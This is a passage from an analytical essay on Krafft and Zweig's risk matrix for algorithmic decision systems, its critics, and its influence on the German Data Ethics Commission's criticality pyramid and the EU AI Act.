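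There is a more general case against such matrices. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with them. An ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high, puts things in order but does not measure the distance between them. Krisper gives the example of a car that leaks half a liter of oil every week and a plane that leaks 100 liters every six months. On his scales the car scores 2 for the amount and 3 for the frequency, which makes 6 when multiplied. The plane scores 4 and 1, which makes 4. The car therefore appears riskier, although it loses 26 liters a year and the plane 200. (Krisper puts the car's loss at about 100 liters, but half a liter a week comes to 26, which makes the example even stronger.)

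Krafft and Zweig avoid this error because they do not assign numbers to the axes or multiply them, but other objections apply to their matrix. People interpret vague categories differently, and a small change in judgment can move a borderline case into another class. Krisper describes a safety standard for cars in which moving from the highest class to the next one down halves the development effort. Harm may also take years to occur, if it ever does, so evaluators rarely find out whether they chose the right class.

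Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, objects that qualitative ratings often mix facts with the preferences of experts and decision-makers. Like Krisper, she recommends calculating probabilities and outcomes instead. That would work for part of the telematics case, where an analyst could estimate the number of wrong premiums and their cost. But the matrix also has to cover a loss of trust in democracy, which is much harder to quantify.

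Krafft and Zweig propose resolving disagreements in a workshop, where consumer advocates, companies, politicians and lawyers would discuss a system until they largely agreed on its place in the matrix. They would also classify comparable decisions by humans, to see what rules already apply to those, and check whether five classes are the right number. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but agreement does not prove that a placement is correct, and a company has an interest in a low class. Paté-Cornell wants to keep two questions apart, and doing so would help here. The participants could first establish how many people the system judges and what alternatives those people have, and only then discuss how much harm is acceptable.

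Krafft and colleagues also stress that the matrix is a heuristic, a rough guide that cannot replace a detailed examination of each case. This is a reasonable defense of the 2020 version, which mainly illustrates how different risks call for different kinds of oversight. It is less convincing for the 2019 version, because if class 3 prohibits certain methods that class 2 allows, an operator needs to know the boundary between them.

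To add up the harm to individuals, an evaluator also has to know how often a system is wrong, but operators must disclose its quality only from class 1 upward. Krafft and Zweig therefore tell evaluators to assume the worst case when information is missing. They put Google's search engine in class 1 because their 2017 study had measured how much it personalized results, but they put Facebook's news feed in class 2 because the same test was almost impossible there. The rule gives companies a good reason to give researchers access. However, almost any system looks dangerous if the evaluator imagines a bad enough outcome, so the participants would still have to agree on which worst case is realistic.

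### Does class 3 have to exclude neural networks?

The most far-reaching duty in the 2019 version applies to class 3, where Krafft and Zweig allowed only explainable machine learning. They included linear and logistic regression, which calculate a result from weighted characteristics, and single decision trees, provided that the data did not contain too many characteristics. Neural networks did not qualify because researchers agreed at the time that the networks' decisions could not be explained. The Algorithm Accountability Lab called this limit a very strong restriction in its handout for the parliamentary inquiry. Taken literally today, the limit would also exclude any system that relies on a large language model, since these models are neural networks.

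The limit exists because tests from outside yield only statistical statements about how a system will probably behave. If an overseer can follow the individual decision, it is easier to find out afterwards what went wrong. But the limit can reduce accuracy. Suppose an explainable program finds 80 of 100 tumors and a neural network finds 90, with the same number of false alarms. The limit would leave ten more patients without a diagnosis, and they might well prefer the neural network even though nobody can fully explain it.

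In 2020 Krafft and colleagues weakened the rule, writing that it "may" be necessary to use only models that humans can interpret. They also mentioned research into making complex models explainable. In their cancer example, doctors provide another safeguard by reviewing the scans that software flags, which are far fewer than the total. The software can find more of the real cases than doctors do, but it raises more false alarms. The review protects patients from unnecessary treatment, though it does not help anyone whose tumor the software misses.

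Methods that explain a neural network after training might make the strict rule unnecessary, but only if the explanations are reliable. Zweig's group is still examining such methods in the Trademas project. Diagrams by the Algorithm Accountability Lab show that explanations have to be understandable and robust when the public uses them to check whether a system is fair, and that an operator who wants to hide discrimination can interfere with the check. An overseer should therefore produce the explanations independently. The other class 3 duties would make this possible because they already provide access to the training data and the learning process.

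## What German and European regulators took from the matrix

In October 2019, nine months after Krafft and Zweig published their matrix, the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the German government, also proposed sorting software into five grades, with a ban at the top. The Commission had 16 members, many of them lawyers, and made 75 recommendations on data and algorithms after about a year's work. Zweig was not a member, so she could have influenced it only from outside.

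### The five levels of criticality

The Commission calls a system's potential for harm its criticality and estimates it from the harm's severity and likelihood. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how much each person could lose, how many people the system affects and how it could harm society. Likelihood depends partly on how large a role the software plays in the decision and whether anyone can reverse the effects.

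| Level | Potential for harm | Measures the Commission proposes | Zweig's class in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures | 0 |
| 2 | Some | Label the system, publish a risk assessment, disclose information to overseers, allow checks during use | 1 |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use where justified | 2 |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, publish the factors, their weights, the data and the model; where needed, a live interface for constant oversight | 3 |
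| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | 4 |

The two schemes are closest in how they define harm. Like Krafft and Zweig, the Commission counts harm to society beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. Both also assess software together with the people who build and use it.

Zweig's class 4 excludes learning systems but leaves room for rules written by experts, while the Commission's Level 5 prohibits an application regardless of technique. Below that level, the Commission has no equivalent of the 2019 rule that class 3 systems must use explainable methods. It does note that public authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and that this may rule out overly complex software.

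The largest difference is that the Commission's scheme has no separate axis for dependence. It includes parts of dependence, such as the operator's market power and whether the operator is the state, but only as influences on severity and likelihood. Suppose a credit program wrongly rejects 5% of reliable applicants. If every bank uses the same program, 5,000 of 100,000 reliable applicants can't get a loan anywhere. If there are three banks whose programs make mistakes independently, all three reject only 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of them, or about 13 people. Programs that learn from similar records make similar mistakes, so the real number would lie somewhere in between. Under the Commission's scheme, an assessor can count the other banks as lowering the likelihood of lasting harm, but only the matrix requires every assessor to consider whether alternatives exist.

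The Commission treated some areas separately from its levels. It wanted courts to use algorithmic systems for peripheral tasks at most, which would rule out using COMPAS scores to decide on a sentence. It also recommended conditions for insurance premiums that depend on personal data, and its German summary gives telematics as an example. Insurers would have to show a clear causal link between the data and the risk, and they could not intrude on the core of private life. The price could differ from that of an ordinary policy by no more than a fixed percentage. With a limit of 20%, for instance, if the ordinary policy cost 600 euros, the monitored one would cost at least 480. The limit would keep the ordinary policy affordable for drivers who refuse surveillance, and the privacy rule would address the objection to surveillance that the matrix leaves aside.

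### How Zweig's ideas could have reached the Commission

The matrix's best-documented route to regulators was through the consumer federation vzbv, which commissioned two reports on algorithms in 2018, one from Krafft and Zweig and the other from the legal scholar Mario Martini. vzbv's position paper *Algorithmenkontrolle* (May 2019) draws on both. Martini and vzbv's director, Klaus Müller, were on the Data Ethics Commission, so at least two of its members had good reason to know the matrix.

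In the paper's footnotes, vzbv credits the idea of regulatory classes with increasingly strict duties to Krafft and Zweig and to the legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer, who was also on the Commission. It takes black-box analysis and the checking of quality measures from Krafft and Zweig. But it cites Martini and a 2017 study by Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner for its list of risk criteria, which includes consumers' dependence on a system for access to a product or market. So the Commission did not get either graded duties or the dependence criterion from Zweig alone.

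One passage is stronger evidence than the number of levels. vzbv wanted operators to publish an assessment covering the data and logic of the model, its quality and fairness, and its bias or statistical error rates, "overall or for certain subgroups". The Data Ethics Commission lists the same items in the same order, almost word for word, in its Recommendation 49. vzbv's footnote on the error rates cites ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and Zweig and Krafft's essay on fairness. vzbv could have taken the wording from the Commission, since it belonged to the Commission, which was already at work in May. However, vzbv published first, and the Commission held its most intensive discussion of draft recommendations in July.

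Marit Hansen, a data protection commissioner and member of the Data Ethics Commission, describes its work in her article *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020). The Commission heard outside experts, whom she doesn't name, and exchanged views with the parliamentary inquiry commission on AI, to which Zweig belonged. Zweig may therefore have had direct contact with the Data Ethics Commission, but the exchange alone doesn't prove it. All members agreed to the recommendations, so readers can't tell from the final text who proposed the pyramid either.

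The five steps prove little by themselves, because anyone who wants one grade for harmless systems, another for forbidden ones and some distinctions in between could easily arrive at five. Zweig's work probably helped shape the Commission's thinking about graded oversight and error rates, but there is no comparable evidence that the Commission derived its pyramid from her matrix.

### Direct uses of the two axes

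The Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 report on AI ethics, by contrast, used the matrix openly. The AI Ethics Impact Group, the researchers behind the report, proposed a label like the energy label on refrigerators, grading a system from A to G on values such as transparency, privacy and justice. Because the matrix classifies how a system is used, a regulator could demand better grades for uses in a higher class. A program with a C for transparency might be good enough to recommend films but not to select job applicants. Krafft co-wrote the report, so its use of the matrix was more a further development than an independent endorsement.

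The German labor ministry's guidelines for AI in employment and social services also use the two axes. The axes suit public services well because people usually can't choose another office. Suppose a job center uses software to decide which unemployed people may attend a training course. A person it wrongly rejects may stay out of work longer, and no other job center will reassess them. Dependence is therefore high. The office can reduce it by having a caseworker review each refusal and by deciding objections before the course begins. Software that only sends incoming letters to the right department would score much lower on both axes, as long as a misdirected letter doesn't make anyone miss a deadline.

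### From the pyramid to the EU AI Act

The Data Ethics Commission wanted its levels to become part of an EU regulation. When the European Commission first outlined its plans in a 2020 White Paper, the German government asked for a somewhat finer grading of risks, according to vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020). The federation still criticized the government's position on grading and transparency. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act included its own pyramid, with banned practices at the top, high-risk systems below them and a group of systems that only have to meet transparency duties.

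Christiane Wendehorst, who co-chaired the German body, has commented on the likeness twice. In her slides, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, she welcomed the proposal on the whole but warned that similar colors should not distract from "very important differences". The proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation and in most cases let companies check their own compliance. In *Datenethikkommission revisited* (2024), she was more satisfied and concluded that EU lawmakers had used the pyramid as a guide. She knows the history at first hand, though she also has an interest in her commission's legacy. Her account supports the influence of the pyramid but does not address Zweig's two axes.

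The Act's method is closer to another idea in the 2019 position paper. Relying on Martini, vzbv suggested that lawmakers use a set of criteria to draw up lists of relevant and irrelevant systems, so that companies would know how their systems were classified. It recognized that such lists would be updated late when a harmless system changed or someone found a new use for it, so it wanted operators to assess the risks of an unlisted system whenever there was good reason to suspect harm.

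The AI Act's list and Zweig's matrix classify recruitment software differently. The Act treats software as high-risk if it targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, however many employers use it. It makes exceptions for minor tasks, such as purely preparatory ones, but not for systems that profile people. In the matrix, job advertising and applicant selection start in class 2, but the class could rise if all the employers in an industry bought the same program, because a rejected applicant would then get the same verdict from every employer.

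The Act's list is easier to apply than the matrix because an employer can look up its duties without estimating harm to society or holding a workshop. But the Act adds no requirements when one supplier comes to dominate the market, the situation that worries Krafft and Zweig most.

The duties also differ. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. For recruitment software, the provider generally carries out the conformity check itself, whereas class 2 requires that an overseer be able to recalculate the system's quality. The final Act partly meets Wendehorst's criticism on explanations by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Lawmakers also dropped a restriction she had questioned, which would have limited the ban on social scoring to public authorities. Companies are now largely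 barred as well from using a citizen score, Krafft and Zweig's original example for class 4.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Until then, a job applicant who suspects that software treated her unfairly must rely on older rules, mainly data protection and anti-discrimination law.

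### Models without a fixed purpose

The matrix and the list both classify uses, so the matrix cannot classify a large language model itself, which has no single use. The same model can write a birthday poem and grade job applications, but only the grading makes it part of an ADM system, in class 2 or higher.

This gap matters because thousands of uses can share the faults of one model. Ten employers may each buy a recruitment program from a different company, with all ten programs built on the same language model. If that model undervalues foreign degrees, an applicant who has one may effectively have one chance instead of ten. An assessor who looks at each program separately will underestimate how much she depends on that model. The matrix could deal with this if assessors also asked which model a program uses.

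The EU added a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which Wendehorst's 2024 slides show as an addition to the familiar pyramid. The Act gives developers of these models separate duties and presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures neither damage nor dependence. A small model that every job center uses could affect more people's lives than a huge one that mostly helps programmers. The Act therefore also regulates how models are used. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool may have to meet the same duties as the provider of a high-risk system. By regulating both models and their uses, the Act covers more than the matrix does here, but the matrix better shows how few alternatives people have.

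### Testing before use or supervision during use

The jurist Ferdinand Müller, the computer scientist Martin Schüßler, and the biologist and computer scientist Elsa Kirchner rejected the pyramid in favor of a matrix with different axes, which sets risks from the technology against risks from its use. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe*, decision systems are too varied for a single scale. Müller's *Ein KI-TÜV für Europa* names the proposal after the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations, which are best known for testing cars.

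The Weizenbaum Institute's matrix avoids a weakness of Zweig's 2020 version, which combines complex software and a lack of alternatives on one axis. Suppose a bank replaces a simple formula with a neural network. Only the technical risk changes, and the bank knows that it needs better tests. If the bank instead becomes the only lender in town, the risk of the application changes, and customers need a way to appeal. But dependence is only one of many things an assessor has to consider under "application", so it is again easy to overlook.

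Krafft and Zweig reject an "algorithm TÜV" if it means approving a program once, on technical grounds, because the risk depends on how the program is used. The comparison with car inspection is slightly inaccurate, since most cars in Germany must be reinspected every two years. The Weizenbaum Institute's proposal also covers the application, so it is not a purely technical test.

Testing before use can prevent the first injury, which later supervision cannot. A test with people who spoke other dialects could have exposed the fault in the Canadian speech test for Alzheimer's before any patient received a wrong result. But a one-time test cannot detect a later change in the market or a new group of users. vzbv wanted approval in sensitive fields such as health and continuous checks afterwards, and the Data Ethics Commission also combined the two. Krafft and Zweig's argument is a good reason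 to keep checking systems after approval, but it does not justify skipping approval where a single mistake can kill someone.

### Too much regulation or too little detail?

Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020) called the Commission's report an important contribution but warned of overregulation. Bitkom, which represents the German digital industry, objected that under the Commission's approach even the algorithm in a drinks machine has potential for harm. The Commission could reply that such a machine belongs in Level 1 and needs no special measures, but a company would still have to work that out for each program, so a small firm with 50 harmless programs would have to do it 50 times. Zweig's approach is less exposed to this objection because a drinks machine does not judge people, so her filter excludes it before anyone applies the matrix.

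In reactions collected in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a professor of media and algorithms at Paderborn supported grading by risk but doubted that five simple levels could capture differences in data, context, users and affected people. He noted that the Commission itself had made special rules for courts and media platforms. A researcher in Münster asked who would set the levels, whether that process would be democratic, and whether inspectors should examine the algorithm or the data. Krafft and Zweig require access to both in class 3. They would have a workshop of interested parties set the levels, though it would have no democratic mandate.

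A system can be classified correctly and still be bad. In *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, written for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel describe criticality as a necessary but not sufficient building block of trustworthiness. A cancer program can belong in a high criticality class and work very well, while a music recommender in the lowest class can be useless. An overseer can use the class to decide how closely to examine a system, and the chain of responsibility to help decide where to look.

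### Can rights be graded as risks?

The most fundamental objection is to grading itself. Wendehorst distinguishes safety risks, such as injuries from an unsafe product, from risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and manipulation. Engineers can reduce a brake's failure rate until society accepts the remaining risk, but it is much harder to call any rate of discrimination acceptable. Suppose recruitment software illegally rejects three of 10,000 applicants because of their religion. Although the total harm looks small, each of the three has been wronged, and sparing the other 9,997 does not make up for it.

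Defenders of grading can answer that a system's level determines how much oversight it gets and does not make any violation legal. The Data Ethics Commission counted the importance of the affected right as part of the severity of harm. It also wanted to extend anti-discrimination law to more cases of automated decision-making and let consumer associations sue operators. Overseers cannot examine every program equally closely, and even a committed defender of rights would probably want them to examine the job center's program before the clothes shop's.

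The answer is weaker where the grade also determines what people can find out. The Commission wanted access to information about individual decisions to vary with criticality, and operators in Zweig's class 0 have no duty to disclose anything in advance. People discriminated against by a system in the lowest grade have the same claim in court as anyone else, but they are less likely to learn of the discrimination.
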